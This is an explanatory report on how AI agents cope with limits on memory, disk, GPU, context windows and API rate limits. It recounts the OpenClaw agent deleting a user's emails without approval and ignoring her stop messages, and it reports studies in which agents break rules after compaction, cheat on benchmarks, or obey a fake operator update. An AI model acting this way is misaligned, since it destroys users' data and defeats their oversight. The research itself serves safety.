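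Some programs can give memory back themselves. *Towards Increased Datacenter Efficiency with Soft Memory* (Frisella, Loayza Sanchez and Schwarzkopf, 2023) proposed that programmers mark data that can be discarded, such as caches, and keep essential data in ordinary memory. When another program needs memory, the system discards some of the marked data. The researchers tested this with the database Redis, changing 25 of its roughly 258,000 lines of code. Redis gave up 2 MiB to another process and neither crashed, but the transfer took 3.75 seconds. Redis's own clean-up code took up nearly all of that time, so a better implementation might be much faster. The prototype is far too slow for a test suite that can need another 3 GB within a second.

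*Resource Deflation* (Sharma, Ali-Eldin and Shenoy, 2019) shrinks whole virtual machines instead of killing them. In many of the paper's tests, taking away half of the CPU, memory, and disk and network bandwidth reduced performance by less than 30%, partly because cloud customers usually reserve more than they use. The method reclaims resources through the application first, then the operating system, and last the *hypervisor*, the software that runs the virtual machines. The hypervisor comes last because it has no information about which data the application needs and may move the wrong pages to disk.

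An agent may be able to reduce its memory use more than most applications can, because it can change its method. It can load a table in chunks, run tests one file at a time or use fewer parallel workers. Each method needs less memory at once but takes longer, so the agent can slow down instead of failing, as it would automatically under a CPU limit.

### A memory controller built for agents

Zheng and colleagues designed their AgentCgroup system around this ability. A small wrapper puts every shell command into its own cgroup, beneath the one for the whole agent, so the system can limit the test suite without also limiting the harness. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects the command to need a lot of memory or a little. If memory runs short, code inside the kernel first delays lower-priority commands and then freezes them. If the kernel still has to kill a command,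 the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the command's error output that gives its peak memory use and suggests a smaller attempt.

Zheng and colleagues tested the part of the controller that delays commands by replaying memory traces from three recorded agent runs, one with high priority and two with low. The traces peaked at 421, 406 and 406 MB, 1,233 MB in total. With only 1,100 MB available and no controller, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With the controller, all three finished. It delayed the low-priority processes 239 times, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. They report this as a rise in survival from 66% to 100%, but the difference is one process out of three.

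Another test provided 1,300 MB, enough for all three peaks at once, and measured speed. The controller cut the high-priority process's 95th-percentile wait for memory by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

Both tests replayed the traces at 50 times normal speed, on a kernel with patches that Linux had not yet accepted. No model was running, so the tests could not measure whether agents predict their memory needs well or respond sensibly to the error messages. Zheng and colleagues also list running the agent and its tools on the same machine as a limitation, and leave separating them to future work. Anthropic and OpenAI already support this separation, which removes the worst consequence of a kill without any change to the kernel.

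The tests also leave out a case that delays cannot resolve. Suppose two agents share 1,300 MB, each holds 600 MB, and each needs 1,000 MB to finish. Only 100 MB is free, so both could wait forever. That could not happen in AgentCgroup's test because the high-priority process could always finish and release its memory. When no process can finish, the system has to swap, checkpoint or kill one of them. Choosing an agent whose transcript and files are saved elsewhere does the least damage.

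### Disk space, processes and GPU memory

Cgroups limit the speed of disk access but not the amount of disk space, so operators limit space with file-system quotas or fixed-size volumes. When the disk is full, the kernel refuses further writes with the error "No space left on device". This is usually less disruptive than an OOM kill, because the program keeps running and the agent can delete old build files and try again. A full disk can still leave files half-written, and if the harness keeps its transcript on the same disk, it can no longer save the transcript. Kubernetes can be more disruptive, since it evicts containers that exceed a limit on temporary storage.

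Some containers have directories that appear to be on disk but are held in memory. Kubernetes counts the files in them towards the container's memory limit, and according to its resource guide, the system cannot delete them to relieve a shortage. If an agent unpacks a 3 GB dataset into such a directory under a 4 GB limit, only 1 GB is left for its test suite. If the test suite needs more and is killed, the dataset stays in memory, so each new attempt fails the same way until the agent moves or deletes the files.

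Limits on the number of processes protect a machine from programs that keep starting copies of themselves. Linux sets the limit for a control group with `pids.max`, which also counts threads. Once the group reaches the limit, Linux refuses to start new processes or threads in it, but existing ones continue. An agent can get stuck at this point, because most commands that would list or stop the surplus processes need a new process themselves. A harness outside the group can still use `cgroup.kill` to end every process in it, including any that start while the kill is under way.

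GPU memory matters to an agent that trains or runs models itself. A program that asks for more memory than the GPU has left normally gets an error, unlike a program that exceeds `memory.max`. The agent can then reduce the batch size (the number of examples it processes at once) and train more slowly. According to Kubernetes' guide, the system allocates GPUs only in whole numbers and never assigns the same one to two jobs at once, so a job that needs a GPU waits until one is free.

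Agents also depend on GPU memory at the company that runs the model. For each token in a conversation, the inference server stores intermediate results, called the *KV cache* (for "keys" and "values"), so that it need not process the whole text again for every new token. In a model with 80 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value and two bytes per number, one token takes

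$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context then occupies about 33 GB of GPU memory.

When the server runs short, it can move a conversation's cache to ordinary memory or delete it and recompute it later. The open-source server vLLM, for example, interrupts some requests, frees their cache and recomputes it once there is room. A server may also drop an agent's cache between requests, while the agent waits several minutes for its tests. If the server can process 10,000 tokens of input per second, rebuilding the cache for 100,000 tokens adds ten seconds to the next reply.

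The server can delete the cache and rebuild it later from the text of the conversation, so the agent waits longer but loses no information. Compaction, by contrast, removes part of the text itself.

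## What is lost when an agent fills its context window?

When a conversation gets too long for the context window, most harnesses replace it with a summary. The agent usually works about as well as before, but it can lose the user's instructions about how to do the work, including those meant to prevent harm.

### What happens near the limit

Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares the window to "working memory". The window holds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tool definitions, every message and tool result so far, and the reply the model is writing. A file the agent read two hours ago takes up as much room as one it has just opened. Caching the earlier part of the conversation makes it cheaper to send but doesn't free any room. Anthropic's recent models have windows of 1 million tokens, and its older ones 200,000.

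If the harness does nothing, the run fails. The API rejects any request whose input is longer than the window, with the error "prompt is too long". If the input fits but the reply doesn't, recent models stop in the middle of the reply. Waiting doesn't help, because the same request will fail again. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code first retries with a lower limit on reply length, and compacts the conversation if that can't work.

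Many harnesses compact well before the window is full, partly because models get worse at using their context as it grows. Developers call this "context rot", and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes it as a second, softer pressure to compact.

The mildest measure is to delete old tool results. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that starts at 100,000 tokens by default, keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces older results with a note that they were removed. It doesn't delete the user's messages, so the agent keeps any rule the user typed but can lose one it read in a file. The agent can open the file again to recover it.

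Some harnesses also save room by handing research to a second agent with its own window. In an example from Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, this subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token answer. The subagent starts without the main conversation, so it receives a rule the user gave there only if the main agent passes it on.

### One compaction, step by step

Anthropic's guide to context editing illustrates compaction with a user who asks Claude to analyse all the files in a directory and write a report. The software counts the tokens in use after each reply, and after more than 50 exchanges the total passes the threshold, which is 100,000 by default. The software then prompts Claude to summarise the task and any constraints, the current state, discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences, so that it or another instance of it can resume the work. The software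 replaces the entire message history with this summary, which reduces the conversation to 2,000 to 3,000 tokens.

The summary in the example records that Claude has analysed 52 files, that its main findings are in `report.md`, and that the user prefers Markdown. It also lists the next step, which is to analyse the remaining files in `/src/legacy`. If the user's first message had also told Claude to ask before opening that folder, and Claude left that instruction out of the summary, Claude would have only its own note to analyse the files.

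*Context Compaction Theory* points out that information that compaction discards no longer reaches the model, even if the harness still has the full transcript on disk.

Harnesses differ in what they keep besides the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that preserves the last few turns word for word, but this doesn't preserve a rule from the start of a long conversation. Claude Code reloads its system prompt, its saved notes and the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, and Anthropic says it also re-reads up to five files. Anything else the user typed survives only if the summary includes it.

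Users can't always check what was lost. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, the item that carries the conversation forward in its API is encrypted and not meant for people to read.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without asking.

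A screenshot shows Yue trying to stop the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 told it not to do that, at 6:02 told it to stop, and at 6:03 wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of which included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and stopped it there.

Yue says the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this as her own account. Her posts don't show the compaction summary, which could confirm it. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. The harness may not have passed them to the model until the current run ended, but that is a guess.

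*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction can cause this kind of behaviour. The researchers gave the open model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox, tools to list, read and delete emails, and an instruction like Yue's. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

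The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%). So compaction can plausibly cause what Yue described, although this doesn't prove that it did in her case.

Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened partly because a summary can also change the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

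### How much a missing rule matters

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect across seven models and nine tasks. Each task starts with a rule, continues with harmless work until the harness compacts the conversation, and ends with a request that would break the rule. In one task, the rule forbids emails to anyone outside the company, and the last request is to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call, here the recipient's address, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. With seven test conditions and three repetitions, there were 1,323 episodes in total.

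No model broke a rule while the full conversation was in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When Chen never stated a rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect.

Chen then used another model to judge whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% when the rule was still there and 38% when it was missing. These figures include runs in which planted text interfered with the summary, but a majority vote of three judges on 81 episodes gave almost the same rates, 0% and 40%.

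Two further tests suggest that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in a long conversation that Chen left uncompacted. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back. Chen also had some models work from other models' summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes with its own summaries but in 53% with DeepSeek's. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries may therefore make a previously reliable agent break its rules.

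Compaction increased violations of organisation-specific rules far more than violations of general safety norms. Five of the tasks used rules that a company might set, such as writing emails only in English or not spending more than $100, and violations of these rose by 50 percentage points. The other four used norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by 6 points. Because of their training, models often refuse such requests even when the rule is missing from the context, but they can follow a company's $100 limit only if the context includes it. A safety test that covers only the general norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

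The rule's location also mattered. Violations did not increase when Chen put the rule in the system message, which the harness preserves. They rose by 50 points when it was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was in the agent's memory notes and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

Every episode ended with a request to do the forbidden thing, and Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, so the 30% doesn't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary use. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke them in 7% of episodes. With a limit of 15 words, 23% survived and violations rose to 28%. However, most of these tests involved a single compaction, and the violation rate rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

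### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen's remedy is *pinning*. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction doesn't touch, and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Agents with pinned rules carried out 99% of the requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in the full conversation.

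A rule has to be identified before the harness can protect it. Chen's method works only on rules that the harness can quote, so it can't protect an expectation that the user only implied. Wang and colleagues automated the identification with a small model that reads each user message and adds any rule it finds to a list. The list kept more than 90% of the rules, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries. On two-choice questions, where guessing scores 50%, the list raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. However, the small model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule that arrives in a file.

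Simpler measures help less. Wang and colleagues found that labelling a rule as an important constraint made it more likely to be kept, but in their tests on tool-using agents no wording preserved more than about 38% of the rules. Asking the summariser to preserve such rules also helped, but it still lost more than 60% of them in long chat conversations. Chen found no violations with a form of compaction that always keeps the oldest turn, but this protects only rules that the user gives at the start.

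A pinned rule is still text that the model has to interpret. When Chen added a recent message with a fake operator update cancelling the pinned rules, agents broke those rules in 17% of episodes. Labelling the rules as the operator's own and saying that nothing in the conversation could override them only reduced this to 10%. The model can't reliably distinguish a real update from a fake one when both arrive as text, so Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel that messages in the conversation can't imitate.

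Pinning can also cause confusion without deception. Yue's instruction was to wait "until I tell you to". If the harness pins that sentence and she then approves one batch of deletions, the agent has to work out whether the rule still applies to the next batch. A harness that asks for confirmation before each deletion avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model remembering anything.

### Why task scores hardly change

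In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that recent models mostly don't do worse work after compaction, even though it discards so much. They ran four models in the same harness on three benchmarks with tasks that can take hours: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program without seeing its source code, and training a small language model. They set the harness to compact at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

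Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with windows of about 1 million tokens, scored about the same at every setting, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction tasks when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or more. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely filled enough of its window to show an effect. Salle and colleagues used only a few tasks per benchmark and two runs for each setting, so they could have missed small differences.

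The summaries preserved the rules less well than the scores. The program-rebuilding tasks begin with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of these rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. The models wrote each new summary from a context that began with the previous one, and nothing restored a lost rule. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

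Salle and colleagues explain the contrast by where the information is stored. The agent's code, notes and test results are on disk, so if the summary leaves out how a function works, the agent can open the file. The rules exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't look up a rule that the summary leaves out. The same difference matters when Linux frees memory, because it can drop data that has another copy and read it back later.

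A user can therefore protect a rule by putting it in a file that the harness reloads after every compaction, such as `CLAUDE.md`. Just saving the old conversation to disk probably isn't enough. When Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where to find the copy, scores did not improve. They don't report whether this kept any rules from being lost, but once a rule is missing from the context, there is little to prompt the agent to search for it.

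A second reason may be that the summary is meant to help the model continue the task. Salle and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on what they need to continue, and they need the rules only to do the task correctly. The models left out constraints that should persist even though the harness's prompt explicitly asked for them.

Records of real coding sessions fit this explanation. In 44 sessions with Claude Code, Salle and colleagues identified 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them but left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to touch.

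The overall figure is much better than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. They mostly inserted rules into long conversations about other topics and tested mainly smaller open models, and both choices probably make losses more likely. The methods they tested kept somewhat more of the rules that were already part of real coding tasks, but even the best method kept only 28.6% of those.

### Did the agents break the rules they had lost?

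Salle and colleagues looked for a link between lost rules and cheating, but the evidence is inconclusive. They write in the main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why agents start to cheat. The counts in their appendix support this only for Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with violations. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 11 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 0 of 10. Most of these two models' violations came after a summary that left out the relevant rule. But their summaries left out most rules nearly every time, so the timing is weak evidence about the cause.

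A more careful analysis in the appendix covers 60 runs with no violation before the first compaction. For each rule and each compaction, Salle and colleagues checked whether the summary contained the rule and whether the agent broke it before the next compaction. Agents broke the rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary omitted it and 0.3% of cases where the summary kept it. This difference rests on only 26 violations and could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Of those violations, 23 involved omitted rules, but about 21 would be expected even if the summaries made no difference, because rules were omitted in 79% of cases.

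The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Users' instructions came up again after compaction in 161 cases, and agents violated 29% of the instructions that compaction had dropped and 19% of those it had kept (p = 0.28). Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropping a rule causes violations, but their data can't rule it out. With so few violations, even a real doubling of the rate would be hard to detect.

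| Test | Violations when the summary kept the rule | Violations when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, email inbox | 2 of 25 (8%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |
| Chen, request to break the rule | 0% of 90 | 38% of 315 |
| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding programs | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 26 of 137 (19%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

The results differ so much mainly because the agents had different reasons to break the rules. Chen's agents always received a direct request to do the forbidden thing, and in the inbox test, deleting emails was the obvious next step. An agent rebuilding a program can do most of its work offline, so losing a rule about the internet often makes no difference between one compaction and the next. In the real sessions, half of the lost instructions never became relevant again.

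Losing a rule from the context window is most dangerous when the rule forbids what the agent would otherwise do next. Instructions to wait for approval are rules of this kind, since they apply when the agent is ready to act.

A full context window stops being a graceful limit when the agent loses a rule it still needs. Task scores may not reveal this loss, and they now make the limit look graceful, at least for recent models whose work is saved on disk. An OOM kill leaves an exit code and CPU throttling shows up in the kernel's statistics, but a lost rule produces no error. Operators who rely on a rule should put it in the system message or in a file that the harness reloads, and should test the agent after a compaction with a request that the rule forbids.

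## Do API rate limits slow an agent or break it?

API access is compressible in principle, because a request sent a minute later usually gets an equally good answer. But most API servers refuse requests over the limit and leave the client to wait and retry, whereas Linux itself makes a throttled program wait. Whether the agent slows down or fails then depends on how its harness, and sometimes the model, responds to the refusal.

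### The token bucket

Many services enforce rate limits with a method called the *token bucket*. The limiter keeps a stock of permits that refills at $r$ per second, up to a maximum of $b$. (The "tokens" in the name are these permits, not a language model's tokens.) Each request uses one permit. In a common variant, larger requests use more permits, so the same method can limit language-model tokens per minute.

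In any period of $T$ seconds, the limiter starts with at most $b$ permits and adds at most $rT$. The number of requests it lets through is therefore

$$N(T) \le b + rT$$

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, proves that a limiter whose bucket holds $b$ permits and refills at rate $r$ lets through at most $b + rt$ requests in time $t$. If the bucket starts full, the permits left at time $t$ plus the requests sent so far equal $b + rt$, or less if the bucket has overflowed and lost permits. The number of permits left can't be negative, so the number of requests can't exceed $b + rt$. With $b = 10$ and $r = 1$ per second, the limiter lets through at most 70 requests in any one minute, although the long-run average can't exceed 60 per minute.

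Suppose 40 requests arrive at once when this bucket is full. Ten go through immediately. If the limiter queues the other 30, it releases one per second, and the last gets through after 30 seconds. If it rejects them, all 30 fail immediately. Network engineers call queueing *shaping* and rejecting *policing*. Both enforce the same $b$ and $r$, but shaping only delays the excess requests, while policing makes them fail unless the clients try again.

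How clients retry also matters. The table assumes that a rejected request uses no permit and that all 30 clients follow the same schedule.

| What happens to the other 30 requests | Requests completed | Last one gets through | Requests sent in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limiter queues them | 40 | after 30 s | 40 |
| The limiter rejects them and nobody retries | 10 | at once | 40 |
| Clients retry every second | 40 | after 30 s | 505 |
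| Clients double their wait each time, from 1 s | 40 | after 63 s | 169 |

Queueing can also cause failures. If each client gives up after 20 seconds, the last ten requests in the queue time out. A limiter that doesn't detect the timeouts will still use permits on those requests, and any client that retries goes to the back of the queue. Queueing therefore delays requests without making them fail only if the client's timeout is longer than the wait. The same is true of a CPU limit, where timeouts must allow for the slowdown.

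### The 429 response and how to retry

A server that rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit normally returns HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests". The response often includes a `retry-after` header with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI advises developers to treat this number as a minimum and add a small random delay, so that many clients don't retry at the same moment.

When the header is missing, the usual method is *exponential backoff with jitter*. The client doubles its maximum wait after each failure and picks a random time within it. One common version sets the wait before retry $n$ to

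$$w_n = \text{a random time between } 0 \text{ and } \min(M,\ d \cdot 2^{\,n-1})$$

where $d$ is the first maximum wait and $M$ is a ceiling. With $d = 1$ second, the client waits up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds before its first four retries.

The random part is called *jitter*, and the last row of the table shows why it helps. Without jitter, the clients all retried at the same times: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds. No client sent a request between the 15th and the 31st second, so the bucket filled up and discarded six permits. OpenAI recommends limiting the number of attempts and the total time spent retrying, and some of its sample code stops after six attempts. In the example without jitter, that would leave five of the 40 requests unanswered.

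OpenAI counts rejected requests towards the limit, so a client that keeps resending a request can use up its own allowance. With any API that does this, retrying immediately is worse than the table shows.

A short wait won't resolve every 429 response. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Rate limits*, an organisation that reaches its monthly spend cap also receives a 429, with the same error type as an ordinary rate limit, and regains access on the first day of the next month. The response has no `retry-after` header, and on the main API it carries the code `enforced_spend_limit_reached`. A harness that checks only the status number will treat a consumable budget as a rate limit and retry until it gives up, whereas one that reads the code can save the agent's work and ask a person to raise the cap.

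### What providers allow

Providers set separate limits on requests and tokens, and raise them as a customer spends more. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

| Model | Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | lowest standard tier | 4,000 | 500,000 input and 100,000 output |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | highest standard tier | 13,000 | 4 million input and 800,000 output |
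| GPT-6 Astra | lowest paid tier | 5,000 | 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | highest paid tier | 15,000 | 40 million |

Google limits requests per minute, tokens per minute and requests per day for each Gemini model, and shows customers these limits in their dashboard. The daily count resets at midnight Pacific time, so an agent that uses up its daily quota at noon has to wait twelve hours, far longer than any normal backoff. Google also limits how much some customers can spend in ten minutes, to $10 or $200 depending on the tier. It returns a 429 error at both limits, but the wait is much shorter at the spending limit.

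Agents usually reach the token limit long before the request limit, because the harness sends the whole conversation with each request. With 100,000 tokens of context and a limit of 500,000 input tokens per minute, five requests a minute reach the limit, even though the provider would accept 4,000. Anthropic doesn't count tokens that it reads from its cache, so if each request adds only 2,000 new tokens, the same limit allows 250 requests a minute. If the cached copy expires while the agent waits for a test run, its next request counts in full.

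The reply can also use up the allowance. OpenAI counts a request as at least the maximum reply length the harness sets, even if the reply is much shorter. A harness that sets this maximum to 100,000 tokens would reach a limit of 1 million tokens after ten requests. For output, Anthropic counts only the tokens the model actually produces.

These limits apply to a whole organisation or project, so one agent can hit a limit because of another agent's usage. Anthropic lets customers set lower limits for individual workspaces, which stops one group of agents from using the whole allowance.

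Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how fast traffic can grow. A company that starts a hundred agents at once can receive 429 responses while well below its ordinary limits. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI tells customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 4 million takes an hour.

OpenAI charges less for a slower tier called Flex, which has the same price as its batch service. When Flex lacks capacity, it returns a 429 error and doesn't charge for the request. The client can then wait and retry, or resend the request at the standard price.

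Google has a tier with the same name at half the standard price, with a target of one to 15 minutes per reply. Google may drop these requests when standard traffic rises. It doesn't move them to the standard tier, since that could cause unexpected charges. An agent that makes 60 requests, each depending on the previous reply, would wait one to 15 hours for the model. Google recommends a client timeout of at least ten minutes.

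Google's more expensive Priority tier behaves differently at its limit. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) explains that Google serves requests above the Priority limit at the standard tier "instead of failing". The response shows which tier served the request. The provider handles this graceful degradation, so the agent gets it even if its harness has no retry code.

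### How retries multiply

Suppose an agent uses a tool that looks up customers through a company's API. The tool's client library tries each request up to three times, the tool server tries each lookup up to three times, and the harness tries each tool call up to three times. If the API keeps rejecting requests, one tool call from the model turns into $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ requests. In general, $n$ layers with $k$ attempts each can produce $k^n$ requests. The model can add another layer by calling the tool three times, which raises the total to 81.

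Engineers call this *retry amplification*, and agent software makes it easy to cause by accident. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times, and that the LangChain framework has its own component for retrying tools. OpenAI's client libraries also retry automatically, so OpenAI tells developers who write their own retry code to turn off the built-in retries or count them towards the same limit. Backoff spreads the 27 requests over a longer time but doesn't reduce their number. The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry.

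*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) tested retry policies in simulations of services that depend on each other, with 100 trials per configuration. When failures were correlated, standard policies cut the success rate by a quarter, while adaptive policies kept it at its baseline. The adaptive policies combine a *retry budget*, which limits how many retries each service may send, with signals from overloaded services. Even a fixed budget of one retry for every ten ordinary requests limits the added load to 10%, whereas making three attempts at every request can triple the load.

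### Why overload can outlast its cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original problem is gone. Researchers call this a *metastable failure*. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines the term as a temporary failure whose effect persists after the failure condition ends.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an example of a server that can handle 300 requests per second and normally receives 280. A short slowdown makes its replies so late that the clients time out and send every request again, which raises the load to 560 requests per second. When the slowdown ends, the server still can't keep up, so its replies stay late and the clients keep retrying. Much of its work goes into answering requests that the clients have already abandoned. While every request arrives twice, the server can't catch up until demand falls below 150 original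 requests per second, although it handled 280 before the slowdown.

In a simulation of such a retry storm, *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* found that the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, an earlier study examined 22 such metastable failures in real systems at 11 organisations, and retries helped to sustain more than half of them.

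*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) explains that a loss of capacity can also sustain an overload. In a 2022 Slack outage, a cache began to miss more often. The misses overloaded the database behind it, and the cache couldn't refill while the database was overloaded. A provider's model servers could in principle fail in a similar way. If delays lasted until the agents' cached conversations expired, each later request would need more computation, which would make the delays worse.

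This is an argument for rejecting requests, even though queueing is better for a single client. Sending a 429 takes a server almost no work, and a short queue keeps its replies fast enough to be useful. The benefit depends on clients backing off. A single agent adds little load, but a thousand agents with the same retry schedule can all retry at once, like the clients in the 40-request example.

### Do agents wait, retry or give up?

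When a provider refuses a request to the model itself, the model isn't running and can't react, so only the harness can wait and retry. When a tool's API rejects a call, the harness often passes the error to the model as text, and the model decides what to do. Most experiments so far concern tools.

*ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks, such as booking a flight or handling a return, and made some of their tool calls fail at random. In its comparison of failure types, agents passed 93.75% of episodes with rate-limit errors, 98.75% with timeouts and 96.25% with a mixture of failures. Gupta also observed that agents abandoned tasks after rate-limit errors instead of retrying. However, each type had only 80 episodes, so the gap between rate limits and timeouts is four episodes, which could easily be chance. The benchmark also used older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and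 GPT-4o.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, found a much larger effect, which depended on the wording of the error message. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on 24 tasks in which one tool call failed because of a rate limit but would have succeeded if the agent had retried it. Each model attempted each task three times with each version of the message.

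| What the error message contained | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| the cause (a rate limit) | 5% |
| the cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| the cause and an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat the named call | 88% |
| the cause and a mistaken instruction to call some other tool | 66% |

Agents told about the rate limit mostly stopped, while agents shown only "Operation failed." often tried again and succeeded. Even a wrong instruction worked much better than "Wait before retrying.", as long as it named a tool the agent could call. Xu and Wu explain that the agents followed the message. The agents had no clock and no way to wait, so an instruction to wait left them with nothing to do.

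Stopping was more reasonable than these scores suggest. Xu and Wu didn't enforce any waiting time, so an immediate retry always worked, but under a real rate limit it might fail again. Their result still matters in practice because many tools return the kind of message that failed. Xu and Wu surveyed 150 popular servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. Of the servers' rate-limit messages, 30 suggested a next step. Twenty of these told the caller to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat.

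Smaller open models also often fail to retry. Woo and colleagues tested how they respond to temporary errors, which include rate limits and dropped connections. When the error appeared only in the tool's result, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. The researchers then kept the failed call in the conversation and added a user message describing the failure and what to do next. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On another benchmark it made no measurable difference.

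A harness, the software around the agent, can avoid the problem by retrying the call before the model sees the error. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested this with agents that had to read files, create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects. Some of their actions met rate-limit errors (429s) that lasted one or five seconds. In the baseline, the harness waited for the limit to clear but didn't repeat the failed call, and the three models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, left GitLab in the correct state in 110 of 144 runs. With one automatic retry, they did so in all 143 runs with a known result.

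Advice to the model was less reliable. In another experiment, Sachin Gupta compared two messages sent to an agent when it tried to finish too early. The neutral message offered another turn. The advice listed the unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step was still blocked. After a rate-limit error, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 45 of 47 runs with the neutral message and 25 of 45 with the advice.

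In 20 matched pairs of runs, the agent succeeded with the neutral setup and failed with the advice. All 20 involved rate limits with a cooldown of a few seconds at most. The advised agents stopped calling tools, although a retry would probably have worked. The same advice made no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol under rate limits, so this may be mainly a weakness of older models.

All 20 agents that stopped reported that the task was incomplete and gave the rate limit as the reason. Across the experiment, an automatic check found no unsupported claims of success in the 1,940 runs it could judge, but nobody checked its judgements by hand, and the required answer format left agents little room to make such claims. There is less evidence on whether agents switch to another tool when one reaches its limit.

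Automatic retries are safest when the server refused the request before acting on it, as with an ordinary 429. After a timeout, the client often can't know whether the server has already acted, for example by creating an issue or charging a card. A retry is still safe if it carries the original request's *idempotency key*, a label that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeat. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models handle this uncertainty correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time.

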